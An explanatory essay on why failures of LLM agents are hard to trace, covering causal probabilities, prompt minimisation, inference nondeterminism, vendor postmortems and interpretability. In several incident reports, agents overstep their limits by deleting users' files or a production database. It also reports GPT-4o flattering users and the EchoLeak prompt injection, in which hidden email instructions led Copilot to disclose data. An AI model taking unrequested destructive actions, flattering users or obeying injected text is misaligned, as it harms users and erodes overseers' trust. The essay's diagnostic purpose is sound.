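# Diagnosing and auditing failures of large language model systems that cannot be traced to a cause

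## What it means to trace a failure to a cause

Large language models are computer programs that continue text. Companies build them into assistants that read files, run commands and change things on a user's machine, and these assistants sometimes do damage that nobody asked for. Tracing such a failure means finding out what made the system do it. The people who try, such as engineers at the developer, outside auditors or users whose files were deleted, often find no explanation, or several that fit the record equally well.

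In an invented case, a user asks an office assistant to delete the outdated budget from a project folder. The folder holds two spreadsheets, budget_v1 and budget_v2, and a handover note. The assistant lists the folder, opens the note, reads in a line from March that the v2 figures are out of date, and deletes budget_v2. But a colleague had corrected budget_v2 in April, so it was the current budget, and nobody had backed it up.

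In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Willison (2026) reproduced the explanation given by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux. Most often, the user had given the model full access without a sandbox (a walled-off environment that limits what a program can touch), and the model had tried to redefine the variable that points to the home directory, then deleted the home directory by mistake. OpenAI considers such deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The company could list the circumstances, but Sottiaux's phrase "an honest mistake" doesn't explain why the model made this mistake in these runs and not in the many others that met the same conditions.

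### From text to action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it carries out a long series of arithmetic operations and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. It computes them using its weights, which are fixed numbers, often billions of them, set by training. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next token in a large body of text and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. For example, if the model completes "to be or not to" with "the", the algorithm adjusts the weights to make "be" more likely. In post-training, developers use further objectives, such as human ratings of the model's answers, to shift its behaviour.

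The model only returns probabilities. Separate software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It usually picks by sampling, which is a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a low T favours the likeliest token. Suppose the deletion error in the budget case depended on a single token, with a probability of 0.88 for "v1" and 0.12 for "v2". At a temperature of 1, the assistant picks "v2" and deletes the wrong file in about 12 runs out of 100. At 0.5, it does so in about 2. At zero, it always picks "v1", although small numerical differences in the serving software can still make supposedly identical runs diverge.

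Two runs with the same weights, prompt and files can end differently solely because of random sampling. This limits what an investigator can hope to find.

The assistant is an agent, a system in which a language model reasons, plans and acts in a loop by calling tools and reading their results. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop in the company's coding agent. The software puts the user's request into a prompt and queries the model. If the model's output is a tool call, the software executes it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a closing message for the user. The budget case takes at least four queries, which produce, in order, the command to list the folder, the command to open the note, the command to delete, and the message reporting success.

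A single turn can contain many such rounds, and the prompt for each new turn includes the messages and tool calls of earlier turns, as OpenAI explains. A wrong sentence that enters early therefore becomes input to everything after it. Some agents also keep a memory of notes saved from previous sessions, and some pass subtasks to other agents and paste the replies into their own prompts. The trajectory is the ordered record of one run, including its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results, and it is usually the first thing an investigator asks for.

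### Where a cause may lie

Someone who wants to explain the lost budget can look in at least six places.

- The serving software, meaning everything between the user and the bare network. CSET gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that refused to criticise the ruling party when people used it online. When users ran the downloaded weights themselves, the refusals disappeared, which put the cause in the layer around the model.
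- The prompt and the rest of the context. Here that means the stale note, or a vague request. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after a change to its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions.
- An earlier step. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* concerns a user of Google's Gemini CLI who reported that the tool's command to create a directory had failed. The tool carried on as if the directory existed, and its later move commands overwrote all but one of his files.
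- The model's internals: some pattern in the activations that tied "outdated" to the wrong spreadsheet.
- The training data or the reward. One medical model described by CSET learned to predict disease from hospital watermarks on chest X-rays. A model that earned high ratings for finishing tasks without bothering the user might have learned not to ask before deleting.
- The surrounding organisation. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* lists what the agent met on the way: a mismatch of credentials, an access token lying elsewhere in the system, no limit on what the token could do, and no confirmation prompt. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds protections, as Live Science's *'I violated every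 principle I was given'* reports.

A single failure can have causes in several of these places. Ezell and colleagues sort them into system factors (training, system prompt, the code around the model), contextual factors (task, tools, information) and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, chose or acted; the term doesn't imply that the agent thinks as people do. They result from the other two kinds of factor and come last before the harm. So an engineer who finds the stale note and an interpretability researcher who finds the misdirected activation may both be right about the same event, and a lax deletion policy may also be a cause.

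### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing describe such chains in terms of faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

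In the budget case, the deletion is the failure. The error is the state, whether in the activations or in the agent's written reasoning, that represented the current budget as the old one. The fault is harder to identify. Candidates include the line in the note and a tendency of the model to trust notes over file dates. Both fit the definitions, because an external fault does harm only where there is a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets it through. The words "adjudged or hypothesized" imply that somebody has to decide where the backward search stops.

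An error need not become a failure, and a confirmation dialog or a backup might have prevented this one from doing so. Faults can also stay dormant until some input activates them. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes an example in the company's coding agent. When the agent could not apply a patch to a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which does no harm unless something interrupts the agent in between or the second patch also fails.

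An error may also do no damage until a later step. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, from the software company Docker, recounts how Anthropic's Claude Code mistakenly created a directory named `~`. When the agent later tried to remove that directory, the command shell read the tilde as shorthand for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. Anyone who examines only the final command will miss the earlier mistake that led to it.

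Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if an investigator can reproduce its activation and elusive if the activation is not systematically reproducible. They judge that most of the development faults left in large, complex software are elusive, because the activating conditions combine internal state and outside requests in rare ways. Sampling makes a language model's failures even harder to reproduce. An engineer who assembles the right conditions for a conventional elusive bug sees the crash, but with a language model the agent may still delete the right file in 88 of 100 runs under those conditions.

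Avižienis and colleagues add that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to come from several coexisting faults. This fits poorly with the habit of ending an inquiry at a root cause, a single underlying factor whose removal would have prevented the failure. The other conditions that helped make the failure possible or more likely are then called contributing factors. Fortune (2026) reports that a coding agent erased a user's live production system when it should only have removed duplicates. The article gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which confused the automation about what was real. The user, Grigorev, wrote that he had let the agent make and execute the changes end to end, which removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. Read literally, the definition of a root cause fits both the setup mistake and the removal of the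 checks, since the agent would have had no reason to delete the system without the mistake and would have been stopped by the checks. In such accounts, the condition called the root cause tends to be the one that was unusual or the one that somebody can fix.

### Measuring the effect of a suspected cause

A plausible story about the note is cheap. To test it, an investigator has to change the note and see whether the outcome changes. In the interventional sense, a cause is a factor whose deliberate change alters the probability of the failure. With x for "the document is in the context", its effect is

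effect = P(failure | do(x)) − P(failure | do(not x))

The do-notation marks a deliberate change. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, represent a system as a set of equations, one for each variable, and define do(x) as replacing the equation that normally determines x with a fixed value and leaving the others unchanged. Making such a change differs from comparing logs of runs with and without, say, a handover note. Users may leave notes mostly in messy folders, and messy folders may confuse the agent with or without a note. Failures would then be more common in the runs with notes even if the notes had no effect, which statisticians call confounding. An investigator who inserts or removes the note in otherwise identical runs removes this confounding.

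Suppose the investigator does this by resampling, which means running the model again many times from a chosen point, with or without an edit. The agent deletes the wrong file in 12 of 100 reruns with the document and 3 of 100 without it, so the estimated effect is 9 percentage points. The standard error is the square root of (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.03 × 0.97)/100, about 3.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 16 points. The document very probably raises the risk, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Four times as many reruns would halve the width of the interval.

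The result also depends on what "not x" means. The investigator could remove the note, blank it, or replace the March line with a correct one, and each choice measures something different. Removing it also removes a tool call and shortens the prompt. Correcting the line comes closer to isolating the effect of the stale information.

### Why the effect does not settle the single case

The user with the missing budget has a narrower question. Would this run, which contained the document and failed, have failed without it? The relevant quantity is what Tian and Pearl call the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the failure would not have occurred without the factor, given that both occurred.

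Reruns do not determine it. To see why, imagine 100 situations that differ in all the small background conditions, the luck of the draw included, and imagine each one played out twice, once with the document and once without. With it, 12 fail. Without it, 3 fail. If those 3 are among the 12, the document made the difference in 9 of the 12 failures, which is 75%. But the 3 might be different situations altogether, ones in which the document would have steered the agent right. Then none of the 12 would have failed without it, and the document was necessary in every one. The counts are the same either way. Nobody can observe one run both with and without the document, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) gives this as the reason why research in the area has concentrated on bounds instead of single values. With p₁ for the failure rate with the document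 and p₀ for the rate without it, the bounds in Tian and Pearl are

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

Here the lower bound is 0.09/0.12, or 75%, and the upper bound is 0.12/0.12, or 100%. If the investigator can also assume that the document never prevents a failure, the answer is exactly 75%.

Several assumptions stand behind these figures.

- There is no confounding. The reruns secure this, because the investigator decides which runs get the document.
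- The failed run belongs to the same population as the reruns: same model version, same settings, same folder. A developer that has updated the model since the incident has broken this one.
- The two failure rates are known. Li, Mao and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation*, point out that the bounds presuppose large samples, and 100 runs on each side are not large. Twelve failures against three give a risk ratio of 4, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 14, so the "75%" could itself lie anywhere from about 14% to 93%.
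- The background conditions, taken together, would fix the outcome. Tian and Pearl note that a system with intrinsic randomness needs other treatment, because there even the outcome "without the document" is only a probability.

When a model samples its output, the last assumption affects the result. If the random numbers behind each draw count as background conditions, the result is the range of 75% to 100%. If every run is treated as a fresh draw from an identical starting state, the result is 97%, the success rate without the document. Replaying the run with the same random seed does not settle which treatment is right, because two sampling algorithms can produce identical probabilities and still turn the same random number into different tokens once the prompt has changed.

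The width of the range sometimes matters little. Tian and Pearl observe that courts have often inferred responsibility from a risk ratio above 2, which puts the lower bound above one half and so meets the standard of "more probable than not". A ratio of 4 easily meets that standard if one takes the rates at face value, but not once one allows for sampling error, so the sensible next step is more reruns.

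Logs of ordinary use can also help, sometimes a great deal, because a rerun experiment averages over cases and the case at hand may come from an unusual subset. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. From the trial alone, one would put the chance that the drug was responsible for a given death at 2/16, or 12.5%. Outside the trial, where equal numbers choose to take the drug and decline it, the deaths are 2 and 28 per 1,000. Combining the two sources gives a lower bound of (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001, or 100%, where 0.015 is the overall death rate outside the trial, 0.014 is the trial death rate without the drug, and 0.001 is the share of people outside the trial who took the drug and died. In these contrived numbers the terminally ill all avoid the drug, so everyone who chose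 it and died would have lived without it. The equivalent for an agent would be to combine reruns with records of when users attach such notes of their own accord.

A companion quantity, the probability of sufficiency, is the chance that adding the document to a run that lacked it and went well would have made that run fail. The same data put it between 9% and 12%, so the document was probably necessary for this failure but would seldom produce one. Tian and Pearl illustrate the difference with a fire that needed both a struck match and oxygen. People call the match the cause because oxygen is nearly always present, so a match is nearly always enough to start a fire, while oxygen alone is not. By that standard the document is a poor root cause, despite its 75% probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl also warn that both quantities are too crude for processes with several stages, where the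 analysis has to include the route from cause to effect. An agent's trajectory is such a process, so much research looks for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the run into a success.

### Three meanings of "cannot be traced"

When investigators report that they could not trace a failure, they may mean any of three things, and the remedy differs.

1. No single cause exists. Several conditions produced the failure together, and a complete explanation is a list.
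2. The evidence cannot pick one out. The available data fit incompatible explanations equally well, a condition called non-identifiability.
3. Finding the cause costs too much, or requires access that the investigator lacks.

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 seems to have had several causes acting together. After an update, the model flattered its users. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that changes which had each looked beneficial may have tipped the model towards flattery when combined. OpenAI offered this only as a hypothesis, even though it had full access to the system. CSET similarly describes the cause of surprising behaviour in general as "rarely just one thing".

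The budget case shows that collecting more data of the same kind may not settle a question. A million reruns would reduce the sampling error to almost nothing, but the investigator would still need a further assumption or another kind of data to narrow the probability of necessity beyond the range of 75% to 100%.

Missing access and ambiguous evidence are easy to confuse, because lack of access often produces ambiguity. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without any action by the user. The attack was a prompt injection, meaning text in data an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. Ezell and colleagues tried to analyse the case from public information and found two explanations that fit the evidence. The model may have failed to distinguish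 the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised that they did not come from the user and complied anyway. Microsoft could examine records that outsiders cannot: the emails and intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning text, the design of the filters around it and the changes made in the patch. Ezell and colleagues expect this material to narrow down the causes. That seems right, though, as they acknowledge, reasoning text does not always reflect what drove the output.

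Investigators can also lose access over time. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing. A failure that was traceable at first may therefore be untraceable a month later. To reconstruct the run, an investigator would need the exact model version, the sampling settings, the code around the model and the state of the tools at the time. In the case of the lost budget, that includes a copy of the note as it was when the agent opened it.

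People who work on these failures disagree about which of the three obstacles is the usual one and how much it matters. Many software engineers expect to find the cause of most failures through good logs, controlled reruns and patient debugging, as they do in other software. Interpretability researchers look for the cause inside the network, in the activations that led to the wrong output. Specialists in accidents and system safety argue that many failures have no single cause, and that searching for one hides the conditions that combined to produce them. Some security researchers would limit what an agent can do, so that people's safety doesn't depend on diagnosing its failures.

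## The view that testing and debugging can find the cause

Many engineers suspect that an untraceable failure is usually one that nobody has debugged properly yet. They argue that a language model system is software, and that most of it is conventional code that assembles prompts, routes requests, runs tools and picks tokens. Version control records who changed which line and when. If the system worked last month and fails today, something changed in between, and an engineer can undo the changes one at a time until the failure goes away. If it never worked, the engineer can remove parts of the input until it does. Because sampling is random, the engineer needs more runs to measure how often the system fails, but can use the same method.

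### Shrinking a failing prompt

Debugging starts with reproducing the failure. In the case of the lost budget, the engineer resamples the run from the point just before the delete command. If a fraction p of runs fail, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At this case's 12% failure rate, 24 runs give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. With five runs, the chance of seeing no failure is slightly better than even. For a fault that affects 0.8% of runs, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 373 runs.

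Next, the engineer shrinks the input by removing a block of text and rerunning. If the failure rate holds, the engineer leaves the block out. If the rate falls, the engineer restores the block and tries removing smaller pieces of it. Software engineers call the automated version delta debugging. The table below shows how this might go for the budget, using invented numbers. Each row starts from the text left by the previous rows.

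| What the engineer removes | Wrong deletions in 200 runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | Starting point |
| An earlier exchange about fonts | 25 | Leave it out |
| The note's paragraphs on contacts and deadlines | 23 | Leave them out |
| The note's line from March about v2 | 6 | Put it back |
| The folder listing | 71 | Put it back |
| The standing instructions, except the description of the delete tool | 26 | Leave them out |

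In the row for the folder listing, failures go up only because the assistant no longer knows the file names and guesses them. An engineer who investigated this increase would make the common mistake of explaining a different failure from the original one.

Only the request, the listing, one tool description and one sentence from March remain. The engineer now changes one thing and compares the results. Suppose that adding each file's modification date to the listing cuts the wrong deletions from 26 to 4. The difference is 11 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The engineer would then have found a trigger and a candidate fix in about 1,400 short runs.

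Small effects take far more runs to detect. The engineer would need about 3,800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 12% and 10%. Removing blocks one at a time can also miss causes that work in pairs, such as two instructions that do harm only together.

When a failure is new, the engineer can search the history of changes instead of the prompt. Repeatedly testing the version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one rules out half of the remaining changes each time, so searching 64 changes takes six tests. This works if a single change introduced the failure and no later change altered it. That condition did not hold in the two investigations that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has described in most detail, because several faults overlapped.

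### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Outputs vary even when the temperature is set to zero, so tests still have to be repeated. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, traces the variation to rounding and to the number of requests that a server handles at once.

Computers store the numbers in a network with a limited number of significant digits and may round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 after the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

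The same request can produce different text depending on how busy the service is. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. In a large batch, each core of the graphics processor can compute a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and adds the partial results at the end. The resulting numerical differences are tiny, but where two tokens are nearly tied they can change which one ranks first, and the texts diverge from that point. A common explanation was that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and add up their results in that order. But Thinking Machines Lab points out that when a processor multiplies the same two matrices repeatedly, it returns exactly the same bits every time.

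To see how often this happens, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In an agent, a near-tie like this could occur in a file name.

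The remedy is to rewrite the routines that add up long lists of numbers so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the system was slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 with the first deterministic version. Improving one routine cut the time to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with the standard software. The company had put little effort into optimising the batch-invariant routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the approach into SGLang, a program for serving models.

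With such software, a developer can replay a failed run exactly if the weights, hardware and software versions are also the same. Customers of a commercial service control none of these. Exact replay is also of limited help in finding causes, because an investigator learns about causes by changing the prompt. After a change, two outputs can differ because the change mattered or because a near-tie happened to resolve differently, so the investigator still has to count failures over many variants of the prompt.

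### Three faults in September 2025

In early August 2025, some Claude users began reporting worse answers. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults in its serving software.

On 5 August, an error began sending some requests for Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got one bad answer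 after another while others noticed nothing.

The second fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of servers that run on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. These servers occasionally assigned high probabilities to tokens that did not belong in the answer, so an English reply might contain a Thai word.

The third goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The system computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits, so the two precisions could rank different tokens highest. In late August (the company's account gives both the 25th and the 26th), the engineers deployed new code and removed the workaround, believing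 they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a routine that finds the most likely tokens quickly. The routine sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which misled the investigators because together the symptoms looked like random degradation. The company's own evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a load-balancing change that seemed routine.

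The compiler bug was especially hard to diagnose. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and even with whether debugging tools were on. Avižienis and colleagues would call this fault elusive, but the engineers succeeded in isolating it through minimisation. They eventually reduced it to a small test program that gave wrong results on the TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors, and they sent the program to the people who had developed the routine.

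Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), announced on 12 September that staff had identified the root causes, 38 days after the first fault appeared and roughly two weeks after the investigation began. Anthropic suspected that the compiler bug had also affected Sonnet 4, but its engineers could never reproduce it there, and they reversed the change on that model as a precaution.

### Three changes in spring 2026

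Seven months later Anthropic published a second account of this kind, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users had complained since early March that Claude Code had become less capable. Three changes to the product were responsible.

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. Long waits had made the program look frozen. This was a deliberate trade-off, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April after users objected.
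- On 26 March, it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning text once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had done what it did, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It withdrew the line on 20 April.

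The changes affected different users on different dates, so their combined effect again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. When *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on 14 April, Anthropic had already reversed the first change and fixed the second, but had not yet shipped the third.

The clearing bug took over a week to find and confirm. It had passed human and automated code review, several layers of automated tests and the company's own daily use of the product. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when testing the builds that customers used.

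Anthropic isolated the harmful instruction by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. The budget example used the same procedure, but here it was applied to a live product. Weeks of testing before release had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. The company says the instruction reduced quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. Testing lines one at a time is least reliable when they interact in this way.

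Anthropic also tried its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the problems. The reviewer found the clearing bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 with access to the other relevant code repositories, but not when it ran on Opus 4.6. This supports the engineers' optimism, since better tools may catch such faults before release. But the evidence is thin, because the company already knew which changes to examine and did not report how often the reviewer raised false alarms on harmless ones.

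### Automating the search for failures

Both investigations began with complaints. Automated testing instead tries to find failures before users do and sort them into patterns. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a search problem with a limited number of questions.

ProbeLLM starts with questions from existing benchmarks and builds a tree of new ones. Each node holds a question, a verified answer, the target model's answer and a mark for pass or fail. The program repeatedly picks a node and generates a new question from it. For each candidate node it computes

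score = E/N + β √(ln N_parent / N)

N is the number of questions the program has generated from that node, E is the number of those the model got wrong, N_parent is the number of questions generated from the node above, and β sets how strongly the search favours nodes with fewer questions. Suppose the model got 6 of 10 questions wrong at one node and 1 of 2 at another, with 12 questions for their parent and β at 0.5. The scores are about 0.85 and 1.06, so the program chooses the second node, where it has generated fewer questions.

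The search has two modes. In one, a language model with access to web search and Python writes a question on a topic unlike those the search has already covered. In the other, the model makes a small change to an existing question, such as swapping a name, to see how far a weakness extends.

ProbeLLM then sorts the failures into failure modes, meaning groups of failures that seem to share a mechanism. A language model describes each error in words, and an embedding model converts the question and the description together into a list of numbers, so that similar failures lie close together. Grouping by the question alone would mostly sort failures by topic. A clustering algorithm then looks for dense groups. ProbeLLM takes a few typical failures from each group and some from its edge, and pairs the edge failures with the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. A language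 model uses these examples to describe the weakness.

Huang and colleagues tested ProbeLLM on 12 models, starting from five benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave wrong answers to between 71% and 90% of ProbeLLM's questions, depending on the benchmark, against 38% to 67% for questions from an earlier tool called AutoDetect. These figures measure how well the search finds failures, not how often the model fails in ordinary use. The model's failures on the existing benchmarks formed 4 groups, while those found by ProbeLLM formed 19. But 37% of the failures ProbeLLM found were isolated cases that fitted into no group, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the share was about half.

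The program narrows a weakness down to a region of inputs. Its description of what the failures share is a hypothesis that a language model wrote after reading examples. Pairing a failed question with the most similar one that the model answered correctly brings the method closer to a controlled comparison, but the two questions may still differ in several ways. To confirm the description, an engineer would have to write new questions with and without the suspected trait and compare the failure rates. The method also needs questions with verifiable answers, which excludes much of what agents do.

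Other tools look for the faulty component instead. In *LLMRCA*, Tan, He and colleagues studied an application that answers questions by searching a set of documents and passing the best matches to a language model. For every request, their system builds a graph that links the components to records of their behaviour, such as processor load, log messages, text length and how closely the retrieved documents match the question. They train a neural network on 1,000 normal requests to reconstruct these values. When a request goes wrong, the network reconstructs the abnormal values badly, and the system ranks the values by how far their reconstruction error exceeds its usual range. It then keeps only those linked to the failed request by an unbroken chain of abnormal values.

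In one example, someone has changed the prompt template to require a 300-word answer when two sentences would be enough. The answer is 298 tokens long and takes 4.2 seconds instead of the normal 0.8. The mismatch between the expected and actual prompts stands out most, and the system reports it as the cause.

The researchers injected 42 faults of 10 types, so they knew the cause of each failure. For performance problems, the diagnostic system ranked the faulty component first in 73.3% of cases when every request contained the same question and in 65.9% when the questions came from a pool of 100. The best of eight existing methods did so in 42.9% and 33.3% of cases. For faults that lowered the quality of the answers, the diagnostic system ranked the faulty component first in 92.9% and 91.2% of cases.

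The quality figures are less impressive than they look. Tan and colleagues simulated an outdated database by replacing the whole document collection with a different one, which directly disturbs the match between question and documents that the system measures. They simulated a fault in the language model by swapping it for another model. Identifying the model as the faulty component is correct in that test, but it would not help someone whose model has not changed and still gives a wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that their measures cannot assess factual accuracy or errors of reasoning, and they leave agents to future work.

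An independent test suggests that older diagnostic tools need rebuilding for this setting. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested 24 methods, most of which analyse resource measurements, by injecting four types of fault into a typical installation for serving language models. Methods that combined several sources of data did best, while those that follow a request's path from service to service largely failed. These methods rely on each request having one clean path, but model servers batch requests and do most of the work inside a single service.

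### The objection that a test shows when, not why

Most of these successes concern the software around the model. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a short post that takes its title from Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) concluded that the models had not caused the problems. Anthropic's engineers also had an earlier configuration that had worked better, and they could compare against it and restore it.

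Critics say the hard cases offer neither advantage. In the budget case, the code ran as designed and nobody had changed anything. From the shrunken prompt, the engineer can learn that the assistant tends to delete the wrong file when a stale line contradicts the state of the folder and the listing shows no dates, but not why the model gives the wrong file a 12% chance under those conditions.

Engineers can find some causes without an earlier version to compare against, because they can create a second version by removing a line from the prompt or adding a date. If deliberately changing the line changes the failure rate, the line is a cause in the interventional sense, whatever happens inside the network. Engineers can also sometimes fix a failure without knowing the deeper reason for it. Anthropic restored the better prompt by withdrawing its limit on response length after scores fell, though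 its account doesn't establish why shorter text between tool calls made the code worse. The model may have been using that text to work things out. Researchers can apply the same approach to records of real incidents by altering one passage and resampling.

The reply is weaker when the developer has to predict the next failure. Adding dates to the listing fixes this prompt, but the assistant may also trust a stale note about contracts, a stale email, or a colleague's outdated comment in a document that carries the right date. Each possibility needs another experiment, and 20 yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations. Tools such as ProbeLLM can sample these combinations more effectively than a person would, but they cannot test them all. If the tendency to trust stale information came from a change in training or in the reward, the developer also has no single line to revert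 and would need another trained model for the comparison.

The share of failures that ordinary debugging can explain is hard to estimate, because developers are more likely to publish a detailed account of an incident they solved than of one they gave up on. Anthropic's six faults show that debugging can succeed on difficult cases, but not how often it does. When a failure begins suddenly and affects many users, it makes sense to start with the software around the model and its recent changes. When an unchanged model has a steady 12% failure rate, debugging can identify the trigger and often reduce the rate. Interpretability researchers hope to find which internal process tied "outdated" to the wrong file, which might let an engineer foresee the trouble with contracts and emails without testing each one.

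## The view that the cause can be read inside the model

The same trigger can cause a failure through quite different internal processes. In the budget case, the network may have given too much weight to the words "out of date", or too little to "March", a sign that the remark was old. Either could produce 12 wrong deletions in 100 runs, but they lead to different predictions about stale contracts and emails. Interpretability researchers try to distinguish such cases by examining the network's activations.

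The best-known argument for this programme comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argues that a conventional program does what a person wrote code for it to do, whereas the developers of a language model only set the conditions under which it learns, and nobody designs the resulting mechanisms. So when a usually accurate model makes a mistake, its developer cannot say precisely why. Testing from outside can reveal a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, only by trying prompts until one works. It is also a poor way to check for deception, because a model that had learned to deceive could hide this in its behaviour.

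Amodei wants a tool like an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of faults in a model before release and show whether a fix had worked. He would bet strongly on this being possible within 5 to 10 years, and he has set Anthropic the goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also worries that this may be too late, because he thinks extremely capable systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

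Unlike plane crash investigators, anyone who holds a model's weights can rerun the failure, record every number the network computes, and change any of those numbers along the way, but the numbers are hard to interpret.

### Dividing a wrong choice among the words of the prompt

Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. In the budget case, the chances were 12% for "v2" and 88% for "v1", so the difference is ln(0.12/0.88), or about −2. Contrastive attribution divides this number among the parts of the prompt. The result might look like this, with invented figures.

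| Part of the prompt | Contribution to the logit of "v2" minus that of "v1" |
|---|---|
| The note's line from March | +2.4 |
| The folder listing | −1.9 |
| The user's request | −0.8 |
| Everything else | −1.7 |
| Total | −2.0 |

To compute the shares, the software starts from the difference and works backwards through the network's layers, which are the successive stages of its computation. It gives each activation approximately

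contribution = activation × slope

where the slope is the change in the logit difference for a small change in that activation. An activation of 2.0 with a slope of 0.3 receives 0.6. Adding up the numbers that belong to a word gives that word's share. One run forwards and one backwards are enough for a whole prompt, so this is cheap. It is also approximate, because networks are not linear, and in practice the shares need not add up exactly.

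A share is an estimate from a single run, and nobody has changed anything to test it. Subtracting the March line's 2.4 from the total would leave −4.4, which corresponds to a failure rate of 1.2%. But when the engineer removed the line, the rate fell only to 3%, because the contributions of the remaining text also changed.

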